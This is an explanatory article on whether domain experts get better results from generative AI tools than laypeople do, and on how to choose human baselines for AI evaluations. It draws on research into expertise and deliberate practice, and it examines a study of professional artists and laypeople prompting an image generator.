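# Does domain expertise predict skill with generative AI tools, and which humans should AI be compared with?

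## What is being compared, and with whom?

Generative AI tools are programs that produce text, images or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. Basic use takes very little training. An illustrator and an accountant can type a request into the same image generator and each get a picture, but it is less clear whether the illustrator will get a better one. Years of studying pictures may help a person ask for the right thing and spot what came out wrong. Or perhaps the program does so much that the user's expertise hardly matters. Researchers have studied versions of this question in art, office work, programming, chess, biology and medicine, and their answers differ.

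An AI system's score of 75% on a biology test means little without a human score to compare it with, so evaluators have to decide whether to test experts or laypeople, and whether to give them AI help. If laypeople with AI do as well as experts with AI, an evaluator who wants to know what "a person with AI" can do may recruit almost anyone. If experts still do much better, the score for a person with AI depends on who that person is.

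To assess a claim that AI "matches experts" or "helps novices", readers need to know which people the researchers tested and what those people had to work with. Even small details of the test can change the result. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people answered 960 questions about images, all from existing AI tests. On some trials, they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. On others, they read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked. Accuracy among the online participants was 66.9% on the brief trials and 81.0% on the untimed ones, with the same pool of people and the same questions. Of the 20 AI models given these questions, 13 beat the human score from the brief trials, but only six beat the score from the untimed trials.

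One test in that study, V\*, involves finding small details in large images. Its published human score is about 99%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best, on two-choice questions where guessing would give 50%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the published one covers the whole test in its original format and the new one covers a sample of 96 questions. But the most likely reason for such a large gap is that participants saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in. A model that scores 70% on those questions has beaten people who could not zoom in, which is a much smaller achievement than beating people who could.

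### Who counts as an expert?

Domain expertise means reliably superior performance on the characteristic tasks of a field. The psychologist Ericsson similarly reserves the term "expert performance" for superior results that a person can reproduce on tasks that capture the essence of the domain, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*. For example, chess masters almost always beat recreational players in tournaments, and medical specialists diagnose a disease correctly far more often than advanced medical students do. This definition doesn't depend on how people get that good, or how much of their skill comes from deliberate practice (effortful training aimed at specific weaknesses, with feedback).

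In everyday life, people mostly identify experts by markers other than job performance. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues, 2002) reviewed the usual ones. According to the summary in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025), they include long experience, certification by an outside body, social acclamation (other people in the field say this person is an expert) and consistency of judgment. Shanteau and colleagues dismissed most of these in favour of looking at how well the person does the job.

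Peer reputation and long experience do not always indicate skill. People whose peers regard them as experts are sometimes no better than novices at the tasks they are supposed to be expert in. Ericsson's examples are picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts. Experienced auditors can differ from one another more than less experienced ones do. Long experience also changes people in ways unrelated to skill. Doctors, for example, have less legible handwriting than other health professionals.

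Burgman and colleagues (2011) ran a more direct test in *Expert Status and Performance*, with 123 life-science experts across six workshops. Participants rated how well they and their colleagues would do on a set of questions, and then everyone answered the questions. The ratings followed conventional markers of expertise. In the first three workshops, years of experience correlated with peer ratings at about 0.5 each time (0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one). Self-ratings correlated with peer ratings even more closely, at 0.68 or above, so the experts largely agreed on who the best among them were. But the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, and the relation was not statistically significant in any workshop. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them. Because the participants were all professionals, the result shows that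 additional credentials are a poor guide to accuracy among people who already have credentials, but it does not compare professionals with people outside their field.

Consistency deserves a closer look, because it belongs to the judgments themselves and not to the person's CV. On its own it isn't enough. A doctor who tells every patient to rest is perfectly consistent. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, therefore paired it with discrimination, meaning that the judge responds differently to cases that differ. They combined the two into an index:

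CWS = variation between judgments of different cases ÷ variation between repeated judgments of the same case

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides how much a person's judgments vary between different cases by how much they vary when the same case is repeated. A doctor who always prescribes rest has a numerator of zero, while one who decides by coin toss has a large numerator but an equally large denominator. To score high, a person must tell cases apart and do so consistently. Researchers can calculate the index without an answer key, so they can use it in fields where nobody knows the right answer, such as grading essays or sentencing offenders. But for the same reason, someone who reliably gets everything backwards would also score well. A high value is necessary for expertise but does not guarantee it, so where there are correct answers, it makes sense to use them.

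Nearly a decade later, in *Decloaking the privileged expert* (2012), Weiss and Shanteau gave the name "privileged experts" to people who hold expert status through education or experience while hardly anyone checks their work. They trace this privilege to a common belief that expertise generalises, so that someone good at one task must also be good at related tasks. They propose certification that covers a specific task, is based on performance and expires.

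Most AI research has not worked this way. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning publications that refer to experts. Many never defined "expert", and few looked beyond formal education and professional certification. Elsewhere in the literature, they found the term applied to people with relevant lived experience, to Wikipedia editors, and even to labels in a reference dataset whose human labellers were never described.

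Still, markers are useful because they are easy to check, and researchers have to find people somehow before testing them. Eisenmann and colleagues, who compared professional artists with laypeople, recruited artists who were actively making art and exhibiting or selling it. These artists had been active for 22 years on average. That is a sensible marker, but it is a mistake to then report what "experts" can do without checking that the people recruited were good at the task in question.

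A "novice" here is a person without training in the domain tested, who may be highly educated or skilled in something else. Of the 50 artists in that study, 47 had a master's degree or a PhD, and the researchers matched the laypeople to them on education. The laypeople were novices at visual art but much more educated than the average member of the public.

### What is a human baseline?

A human baseline is a human score on an evaluation's tasks, which evaluators use to interpret the AI system's score. The people who produce it are baseliners. There are two main choices to make about them, expert or novice and with AI or without, and so there are four main kinds of baseline:

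- The unaided novice: what someone without training can do when AI is not available.
- The unaided expert: what the field's skilled people can do without AI. This is usually what people have in mind when they say that a model has reached "expert level".
- The assisted novice: what someone without training can do with an AI tool.
- The assisted expert: what skilled people can do with the same tool.

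The comparison an evaluator needs depends on the claim they want to make. "Unaided" means without AI, but people described as unaided can often still use the internet and reference works. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, gives an example of a well-reported expert baseline. The hypothetical experts in it have eight hours, molecular modelling software, and unrestricted internet access except for AI assistants. They are paid $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. Without the internet and the bonuses, the same people would presumably score lower, and any model would look better by comparison.

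The standard therefore calls for a report to give the number of participants, their qualifications and specific fields, how the evaluators recruited them, how long they had, what tools they could use and what incentive they had to try hard. McCaslin and colleagues point out that "expert" is open to interpretation and could cover expertise with little relevance to the threat being studied. Their example report illustrates how the baseline for one group of experts can vary by topic: its invented microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them. If participants don't put in much effort, the human score will be too low, and readers may conclude that a model is more dangerous than it is.

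Few reports of AI tests give nearly this much detail. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduced tests of image understanding, and 52 had no human baseline. More than a quarter gave a human score without the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the human testing was done well or badly.

### What could "experts are better with AI" mean?

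Even if a study has no flaws and measures everything worth measuring, its results can be read in ways that seem to contradict each other, because the claim that expertise predicts skill with AI has at least three meanings.

The claim that domain expertise predicts skill with generative AI tools may mean that experts reach a higher assisted score, that is, they produce better work when everyone has the tool. It may instead mean that experts gain more from the tool. This gain is usually called uplift, the difference in performance between people with AI access and people without it. Or it may mean that experts add more to what the model does alone. Measuring this requires the standalone score, which is what the AI system achieves with no human input beyond the evaluator's instructions.

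In an invented example, novices and experts take a test marked out of 100, some with an AI model and some without. The model also takes the test alone and scores 75.

| Invented scores | Without AI | With AI | Uplift | Against the model alone (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20 | 60 | +40 | −15 |
| Experts | 70 | 80 | +10 | +5 |

Whether expertise predicts skill with AI here depends on the measure. The experts score higher with AI, 80 against 60, but the novices gain four times as much from it, 40 points against 10. One newspaper could report that AI narrows the gap and another that expertise still matters, and both would be right. The gap between the groups with AI (20) equals the gap without it (50) plus the experts' gain minus the novices' gain (10 − 40 = −30). AI can therefore help novices more and still leave the experts ahead, as long as the experts began far enough ahead.

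Comparing each group with the model alone subtracts the same 75 from both assisted scores, so the group with the higher score still ranks higher. But this comparison also shows whether each group does better or worse than the model by itself. The experts with AI do 5 points better, so they are contributing something. The novices with AI do 15 points worse. They may have left out a detail that the model needed, or overruled a correct answer because it looked wrong to them. They would have done better to give the model the full question and copy its answer.

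A large uplift is also weak evidence of skill, because a novice can get one by copying. Skill with AI is the ability to get good results from an AI tool, over and above what one can do alone. A novice who pasted in each question and handed in each answer untouched would score about 75, an uplift of 55 points, while showing hardly any skill. The experts' 80 is ambiguous too, because they could already get 70 without help. Measuring uplift in points is also somewhat arbitrary, since an expert at 70 can gain only 30 points and a novice at 20 can gain 80. If the experts had reached 90 instead of 80, they would have gained fewer points than the novices (20 against 40) but a larger share of the points available to them (two thirds against a half).

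The choice of baseline matters just as much when evaluating the model. The model alone scored 75, higher than unaided experts (70) but lower than experts who used it, so the claim that AI outperforms experts holds here only for experts working without it. The model's score also doesn't imply that it turns novices into experts, since novices who used it scored 60, 10 points below unaided experts.

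Studies seldom measure all five numbers. In the experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues, artists and laypeople wrote prompts for the same image generator, and the language model GPT-4o did the same tasks without a human partner. That gives two assisted scores and something close to a standalone score. Nobody drew anything by hand, so there are no unaided scores. The experiment can therefore show which group scores higher with AI, but not which group improves more by using it. The comparison between AI and humans also depends on whether AI is measured against the average person or the best. In the task that called for creative departures from a given picture, GPT-4o did slightly better than the average artist, but it never beat the best people in the study.

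## What does research on expert performance predict?

Psychologists spent decades studying experts before generative AI existed, mostly in chess, music and sport. Their studies give some idea of what experts have that other people lack, and how much of it carries over to an unfamiliar task. They also help explain how someone can do a job for years without getting much better at it. However, they cannot show who gets good results from a chatbot.

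### The violinists of West Berlin

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) is the most influential account of how people become experts. It reports on 30 violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin, in three groups of ten. Professors nominated the "best" violinists, who had the potential for careers as international soloists, and a group of "good" ones from the same department. The third group were training to be music teachers, in a department with lower admission standards. The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin. They also rated how much various activities improved their playing, and kept a diary for a week in 15-minute blocks.

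By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Their histories were otherwise similar, as they had started at about age eight on average and all had practised for at least ten years. Years of practice therefore would not have identified the best violinists, but hours of solitary practice did distinguish the groups on average.

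The students thought some kinds of playing were more useful than others. Of the 30, 27 gave practice alone their highest rating for relevance, and it averaged 9.8 out of 10. Playing alone for fun averaged 5.7, although an onlooker would struggle to tell the two apart.

Ericsson and colleagues used the term "deliberate practice" for the activities that a teacher designs for a student to do between lessons. They contrasted it with play, which people do for its own sake, and with work, where people have to perform well straight away. Mistakes at work have consequences, so workers stick to methods they trust. Deliberate practice also allows more repetition. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two might test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can work on that weakness several hundred times.

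*Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (Ericsson, 2020), a later defence of the idea, lists five conditions for deliberate practice. The learner has a well-defined task with a clear goal, can do it alone, gets immediate feedback they can act on, and can repeat the task or a similar one. The fifth condition is a teacher who tailors the practice to the learner. Practice that meets every condition except the teacher is called "purposeful practice". *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes "naive practice" as merely taking part in an activity, such as playing tennis with friends or doing one's job as the demands come in.

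In their 1993 paper, Ericsson and colleagues claimed that differences in people's ultimate performance could "largely be accounted for" by how much they had practised. They rejected any important role for innate ability, except for height and body size in some sports. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the research famous in his book *Outliers* (2008) as the "10,000-hour rule", which Ericsson disliked. Ericsson and Harwell wrote that there is no magic number and that Gladwell's examples counted public performances and other work as practice. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours.

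### How much does practice explain?

Researchers usually measure how well practice predicts performance by the variance explained, the share of the differences in performance between people that is associated with differences in how much they practised. It equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 means that practice explains 25% of the variance in performance.

This number measures how much of the difference in skill between people practice explains, not how much practice helps any one person. If every student at a music school practised exactly 20 hours a week, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, however much each of them had gained from it. One person's gains can be very large. In an early experiment, a college student spent more than 200 hours practising memorising random digits and went from recalling 7 to recalling 79.

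*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) pooled the results of 88 studies with 11,135 participants. It counted as practice any structured activity that people do to improve, whether or not a teacher designed it. After a slight revision to the figures in *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018), practice explained 14% of the differences in performance overall. That is a solid relationship by the standards of psychology, but it is far too small to say that practice largely explains those differences.

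Ericsson and Harwell objected that much of the activity counted in the pooled studies was not deliberate practice. It included nursing students attending lectures, football teams training together and athletes watching their sport on television. Ericsson and Harwell reanalysed the same studies and kept the results that met three requirements: the study measured reproducibly superior performance, the practice aimed to improve that performance, and people practised alone or under individual supervision. Only 14 results met all three. In those, practice explained 29% of the differences in performance, about twice the earlier estimate.

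| Domain | Macnamara et al., corrected | Results pooled | Ericsson and Harwell | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 11 | 25% | 5 |
| Music | 23% | 28 | 50% | 3 |
| Sports | 20% | 60 | 34% | 5 |
| Education | 5% | 51 | 10% | 1 |
| Professions | 1% | 7 | no result qualified | 0 |

The stricter definition made almost no difference for games and a large one for music, though the music figure is based on three results. The bottom row, on the professions, matters most for AI at work, but Macnamara et al. had only seven results for it, covering 321 people, and Ericsson and Harwell had none. The 1% may mean that practice explains little of the difference between good and mediocre professionals, or it may just as well mean that hardly anyone has measured professional practice properly.

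The violinist study has not replicated well. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated it with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group each violinist belonged to, and the violinists did not know that there were groups. By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for 8,224 hours and the good ones for 9,844. The theory predicts the opposite order, though the difference was not statistically significant. The less accomplished group had practised for 4,558 hours, significantly less than the good violinists. Practice explained 26% of the differences in skill, compared with 48% in the original study.

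Thirty-nine people is still a small sample, and recruiting them took more than four years. The Cleveland students had also entered far more competitions than the Berlin students, so they may have been better players overall, and differences in practice may matter less among the very best players. Even so, the two studies together suggest that serious players practice much more than less serious ones, but that factors other than practice explain who is best among the serious players.

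Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, reviewed the debate and accused Ericsson of changing his criteria for deliberate practice. In some papers he had written that a teacher must design the practice, and in others that the performers could design it themselves. When he first responded to the 2014 analysis, he rejected 87 of its 88 studies, including several of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell later accepted some of the rejected studies. Ericsson replied that his definition had never changed, and that earlier papers had described activities that met some of the criteria without meaning that they met all of them. His critics are more convincing on this point, because the wording in several of the papers is hard to read any other way. He was right, though, that sitting in a lecture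 is a poor example of what he meant by deliberate practice.

Part of the dispute is about measurement error. People misremember how much they practised, and any one measure of skill is imperfect too. Random errors like these make a correlation look weaker than it really is. To correct for them, researchers divide the variance explained by the reliability of each measure, a number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (no error). Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for remembered practice and 0.8 for performance:

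29% ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 61%

On that figure, practice explains most of the differences. But Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates higher, at 0.7 to 0.8 or above. Hambrick and colleagues calculate that if both measures have a reliability of 0.8, practice explains about 46% of the differences in the same data. Whether practice explains more than half of the differences therefore depends on how well we assume people remember how much they practiced as teenagers.

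The errors may not be random either. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that good players might assume they must have practised a lot and overstate their hours, which would make the correlation too strong. The 2014 analysis provides some support for this. As first published, it found that practice explained 20% of the differences in performance in studies that interviewed people about their past, 12% in studies that used questionnaires, and only 5% in studies where people or computers logged the practice as it happened. But these were different studies of different activities, so memory may not fully explain the gap.

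Factors other than practice clearly matter too. Chess masters at a club in Buenos Aires reported practising for between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to reach that level. General cognitive ability helps people learn complex skills faster, and it continues to predict job performance. Among 10,088 people in 31 military jobs, its correlation with hands-on performance fell from 0.34 to 0.21 over the first couple of years and then levelled off. So if lawyers get more out of a chatbot than laypeople do, the reason may be their legal knowledge or whatever got them through law school. Matching the groups on education, as Eisenmann and colleagues did with artists and laypeople, removes some of that doubt.

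Both camps nevertheless agree that all experts acquire their specialised knowledge gradually through some kind of training, rather than being born with it, and that some kinds of experience teach much more than others. The predictions about AI depend on these points, not on whether the right figure is 14% or 61%.

### What chess masters remember

What experts learn through this training is quite narrow. The classic evidence comes from *Perception in Chess*, in which Chase and Simon (1973) tested three players, ranging from a master to a novice. In one task, the players copied a chess position that stayed in view. In the other, which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had introduced, they looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory.

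After looking at a chess position for five seconds, masters can put back nearly every piece, while novices manage three or four. Most people can hold only about seven unrelated items in short-term memory, so masters cannot be memorising the pieces one at a time. Chase and Simon found that players put pieces down in bursts separated by pauses, and that when copying a position, they glanced back at the original between groups of pieces. They used the pauses and glances to work out which pieces a player had taken in together. On their account, a master has thousands of familiar clusters, or "chunks", stored in long-term memory, and sees a handful of them on the board where a novice sees two dozen separate pieces.

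If chess masters rely on familiar clusters of pieces, they should lose their advantage when those clusters are missing. When experimenters scatter the pieces at random, masters recall hardly more than novices, so they do not have better memories in general. Ericsson and colleagues described the same pattern across fields. Experts have vastly better memories for realistic material from their own domain, but not for random rearrangements of it or for material from outside it. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reports that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, presumably because even these contain a few familiar clusters by chance.

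These stored patterns also help players choose moves. De Groot found that world-class players identified promising moves sooner than weaker experts did, without considering many more moves. He judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Much of a master's skill therefore lies in seeing what matters in a position, which helps in judging somebody else's move as well as in finding one's own.

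Psychologists call it "transfer" when a skill learned on one kind of task improves performance on another. The chess results suggest that an expert's skill transfers poorly, and there are signs of this even between tasks that look closely related. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study of 16 musicians who were tested on sight-reading, which means playing an unfamiliar piece without preparation. Their scores correlated at 0.63 with the hours they had spent accompanying other performers, which involves a lot of sight-reading, but at only 0.32 with their hours of deliberate practice on the same instrument. In such a small group, the 0.32 correlation might be due to chance.

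### When does experience produce skill?

The condition for improvement that researchers cite most often is motivation, meaning that learners pay attention to the task and try to get better. But Ericsson and colleagues concluded from a century of laboratory studies that even highly motivated people improve very little without adequate feedback. Learners must also use the feedback. When researchers filmed children aged seven to nine practising their instruments, the children mostly played through the piece a few times without noticing their mistakes, and got hardly any better.

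Practice also helps only if there is something to learn. Ericsson gives the example of a motivated student of tarot reading who has an experienced teacher and does all the assigned exercises. The student is still very unlikely to get better at predicting clients' futures, because the cards carry no information about the future.

Most professions lie somewhere between chess and tarot. Macnamara et al. classified activities by how predictable they were, based on how much the situation can change while a person is planning and acting, and how many different actions are possible. They expected practice to explain more of the differences in performance in predictable activities, and it did. In the figures as first published, practice explained 24% of the differences in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones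 such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Training pilots for emergencies can still be worthwhile, but the number of hours they have trained is a poor predictor of which of them will handle one best.

These conditions help explain the stock pickers and psychotherapists whose reputations are better than their results. A chess player knows who won when the game ends. A stock picker may make money through luck, and a therapist may never hear what became of a former patient. Both can have long careers without feedback that would correct their mistakes.

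Even in a field with excellent feedback, extra years of practice may not improve performance. One study compared young expert pianists with professionals aged 52 to 68. The older group had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, over three times the younger group's 17,927, but played no better on tasks designed to represent musical performance. Ageing may have cancelled out some of the benefit of the extra practice. Ericsson and Harwell argue that much of the older pianists' practice after music school maintained skills they already had, and that practice from the last ten years best predicted how well they played.

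### How settled methods get in the way

Experienced people also tend to stop looking for better methods. The evidence closest to AI concerns ordinary software. Ericsson and colleagues, citing a 1992 review, note that highly experienced users of computer applications use a small set of commands and avoid learning a larger, more efficient set. The commands they know work well enough, and looking for others would take time away from their work.

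People can get stuck in this way on very simple tasks. In the research on memorising digits, one participant kept repeating the digits, as most people would, and barely improved despite extended practice. That person needed a different method, since everyone who found ways to connect the digits to things they already knew improved dramatically.

People's performance can plateau for years while they are still far below their limit. In research from the early 1920s, typesetters with around ten years of experience increased their output by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks once a bonus scheme rewarded them for improving.

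These findings are evidence that habit keeps people from finding better methods. They are weaker evidence that experts' habits make them worse than newcomers at a new way of working. A person who knows only a few commands in a program will usually still get more done than a beginner who knows none. Habit would put experts behind only if their old method were a real handicap with the new tool and newcomers found the better method reasonably quickly.

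### Four predictions about AI

The research suggests four predictions about who gets good results from AI tools. All four are inferences, because the studies of violinists and chess players neither involved nor considered AI.

Experts should do better than laypeople where the tool still needs their knowledge, either to frame the task or to judge the result. A person who doesn't know the field may leave out the most important detail when asking an AI model for help. An expert can also see quickly what is wrong with the answer, much as a chess master can with a position from a real game. Artists' trained eye might help them in this way with an image generator. But the random chessboards suggest a limit, because experts have learned the patterns that turn up in human work, including the usual human mistakes. If an AI tool makes mistakes that no professional would make, experts have less relevant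 experience, and their advantage in spotting errors may be smaller than they expect.

Experts' advantage should shrink where the tool supplies the domain knowledge. Chess masters are better than novices because they know more about chess, not because they have better memories or quicker reactions in general. A novice who can get the same knowledge elsewhere therefore loses much of the handicap, and a beginner who copies every move from a chess engine plays as well as the engine. In most tasks, the novice still has to ask for the right thing and recognise a good answer, so some of the gap may remain.

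Using AI well should also require its own practice with feedback, which years in a field don't provide. If hours spent practising set pieces barely predict how well a musician sight-reads, years of practising medicine are unlikely to teach anyone how to work with a chatbot. Years of using AI may not help much either. Someone who has asked a chatbot to draft emails every day since 2023 has done a lot of naive practice, and may have settled into a routine within the first month. The practice may not require a teacher. In Ericsson and Harwell's analysis, practice with a teacher or coach correlated with performance at 0.56 and practice without one at 0.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

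How quickly people learn to use AI will depend on whether they can tell when it has gone wrong. Someone who asks for a picture of a red bicycle can see whether they got one, but someone who asks about a drug interaction may never find out that the answer was false, and so learns nothing from the mistake. Experts can check answers in their field themselves, which gives them feedback that laypeople don't get. They may be no better with the tool on the first day but might improve faster, and an hour-long experiment would not show this.

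Finally, experts' habits may keep them from using AI tools well. Unlike novices, experts have well-tested routines, and they have good reason to keep them because mistakes in their jobs can be serious. They may use an AI tool for only one small step in their usual routine, or give up on it after a bad first result, when a different way of working would have served them better. This is the least certain of the predictions, because the evidence shows only that people fail to improve, not that they fall behind beginners.

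Predictions that point in different directions risk explaining any result. If experts do better, one can say that using the tool well required their knowledge, and if they do no better, one can say that the tool supplied that knowledge or that habit got in the way. Hambrick and colleagues complain that the theory of deliberate practice became impossible to refute in a similar way, because its supporters could always decide afterwards which studies counted.

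Researchers can avoid the problem by using the model's standalone score to commit to a prediction beforehand. If the model alone does about as well as unaided experts on a task, it is probably supplying most of the knowledge the task requires, so experts using it should have only a small lead over novices using it. A large lead would count against the prediction. To test for habit, researchers could take experts of equal skill, give half of them supervised practice with the tool, and see whether those experts change how they work and get better results.

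## Do professional artists get better images from AI than laypeople?

Professional artists got modestly better images from AI than laypeople did in an experiment with 50 artists and 49 laypeople. Eisenmann and colleagues released the results in January 2025, and had preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Image generators are a good way to test whether expertise carries over to AI tools, because they do the part of an artist's work that needs a trained hand, but a person still has to decide what the picture should look like.

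### Why might an artist's training help?

Eisenmann and colleagues expected artists' skills to carry over to AI tools only if the task drew on skills that artists have and the tool let the user's skill affect the result. Earlier studies had found artists better than other people at a range of visual tasks, but not at logical reasoning, arithmetic or word tasks, so there would be little reason to expect them to get better essays from a chatbot. Artists would also have no advantage with an image generator that made a perfect picture from any request, or with one that ignored most of what people typed.

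The classic evidence that artists see differently is a 2001 study in which the psychologist Aaron Kozbelt compared art students with students of other subjects. They did twelve drawing tasks and four tasks that involved no drawing, such as recognising the subject of a blurred picture, finding a camouflaged object and mentally rotating a shape. The art students did better on both kinds, so their advantage went beyond manual skill. Kozbelt concluded that artists analyse what they see much as novices do, but more proficiently, probably because they have spent so long looking at things in order to draw them. The study can't rule out that people who already have strong visual skills are more likely to go to art school. Later research has mostly, but not always, found similar advantages, for example in visual memory.

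Unlike drawing, prompting requires artists to put the picture into words. Artists aren't better with words in general, but Eisenmann and colleagues expected them to know the right words for styles, objects and composition. Their experiment tests seeing and describing together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

### One prompt, thirty words

Everyone in the experiment used Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, an openly available generator that makes a picture within seconds. After two practice rounds, the participants saw four pictures, one at a time, and tried to write prompts that would reproduce each one as closely as possible. The pictures were a jungle landscape, a cubist basket of apples, a couple talking on a bench, and a cartoon tree reading in a library.

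They then saw four more pictures and, for each, had to produce an image as different as possible in content and style. To make this harder, each prompt began with a fixed phrase that described the original, such as "A photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper". The participant whose image differed most from the Mini Cooper photo put the car in a closet with a woman in a red dress and 20 friends celebrating her birthday. Another participant, given a painting of a penguin, did well by hiding the penguin in a box.

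For each picture, participants had two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words. The generator made four images from it, and participants had 30 seconds to pick the best one. They got only one prompt per picture, so they couldn't try again after seeing the images, as people normally do with these tools.

A computer program scored the images, with no human judges. The program, CLIP, is a neural network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar subjects or a similar look get similar lists. Each list can be thought of as an arrow pointing in some direction, and the score, called cosine similarity, measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

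cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

Here A · B means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), A · B is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both arrows have a length of 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Higher similarity to the original was better in the copying task and worse in the creative task. The main analysis averaged the scores of all four images from a prompt, which reduced the effect of a single lucky image.

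### How much better were the artists?

In the copying task, the artists' images scored 0.03 higher than the laypeople's, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.01 to 0.04. In the creative task, the artists' images were 0.02 further from the original than the laypeople's, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.04, which barely excludes zero. The best image in each task came from an artist.

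Nearly everyone's copies scored high on a scale that goes up to 1, with the best in the study at 0.98, so there wasn't much room for differences. The gap of 0.03 between the groups was almost as large as the typical spread within them, with a standard deviation of 0.032 for the artists' copies and 0.041 for the laypeople's. In the creative task, the gap was closer to half the spread. Eisenmann and colleagues also report that knowing whether an artist or a layperson had written the prompt explained about 3% more of the variance in copying and 1% more in the creative task. These figures are for individual attempts, which can go well or badly whoever makes them, so they understate the difference between the average artist and the average layperson.

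*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* gives a rough idea of how large a difference of 0.03 is. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to copy a picture in ten tries and also scored the results with CLIP. People using the image generator DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using its predecessor, DALL-E 2. By that measure, being an artist made more difference than a new generation of the software, although the two studies used different pictures and generators.

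The artists were no better than the laypeople at choosing among the four images. This is weak evidence about their visual judgment because the four images from each prompt were so alike, with an average similarity of 0.93 in the copying task and 0.91 in the creative one. The study also used CLIP to determine which choice was "best", so an artist who preferred an image for its composition might have got no credit for it. Participants couldn't revise their prompts either, so artists couldn't benefit from noticing what had gone wrong.

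Experience with AI made no reliable difference either. The artists reported more experience than the laypeople (an average of 1.68 against 1.04 on a scale from 0 to 3), but they still did better after the analysis adjusted for this. Experience may still help slightly. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people who used image generators at least weekly rated their images as somewhat closer to what they wanted than less frequent users did (an average of 19.7 against 17.6). The difference was just short of statistical significance, and it disappeared when people had a system to help them work out their prompts.

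Artists were more likely than laypeople to specify a style in their prompts, and prompts that did so scored better. Longer prompts also scored better, but the artists' prompts were only slightly longer (116 characters against 103), and that difference could be chance. Naming particular objects and colours was risky for everyone, because a wrong detail could spoil the image.

### Skill or motivation?

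Most of the artists were personal and professional contacts of one of the researchers, while the laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone was offered €3.75, and 22% of the artists turned it down because they cared more about contributing to the research. People who do a colleague a favour may try harder than people who do paid surveys, and matching the groups on education and on whether their first language was English wouldn't correct for such a difference.

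Eisenmann and colleagues reply that intrinsic motivation is part of what makes artists artists, and that it may be impossible to give both groups the same motives. That is a good answer if the question is who will get better images in practice. It is less convincing as a defence of their main claim, that artists' visual skills transfer to the new tool, because people with no visual training can also write more careful prompts by trying harder. Paying a bonus for the best images, as Jahani and colleagues did, would have helped to narrow the difference in motivation.

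Enthusiasm for AI, at least, probably doesn't explain the difference. In comments after the experiment, 27 laypeople but only nine artists were positive about AI.

They defend the small effects by arguing that information gets lost when people turn an idea into words, when the generator turns the words into an image, and when CLIP turns the image into numbers, so a difference that survives all three steps must reflect a deeper one. But only the loss at the last step is measurement error. If a generator leaves out half of what an artist asks for, the artist gets a worse picture, and the advantage of being an artist really is smaller.

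### Is a more distant picture more creative?

The copying score measures roughly what it should, since a good copy is by definition similar to the original. Jahani and colleagues repeated their analysis of copied images using DreamSim, a measure designed to agree more closely with human judgments of similarity, and got consistent results.

The creative score is harder to defend. Eisenmann and colleagues use a standard definition of creativity, original ideas that are useful, but distance from a reference picture measures at most originality. A jumble of unrelated objects could score well. To test for this, they added random words to the fixed phrases. The resulting images were on average closer to the originals than people's images were, and so scored lower, though a long list of random words could beat a short or badly written prompt. They also point out that distance between ideas predicts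 creative performance in other tests, and that automatic scores are more objective and easier to reproduce than human ratings.

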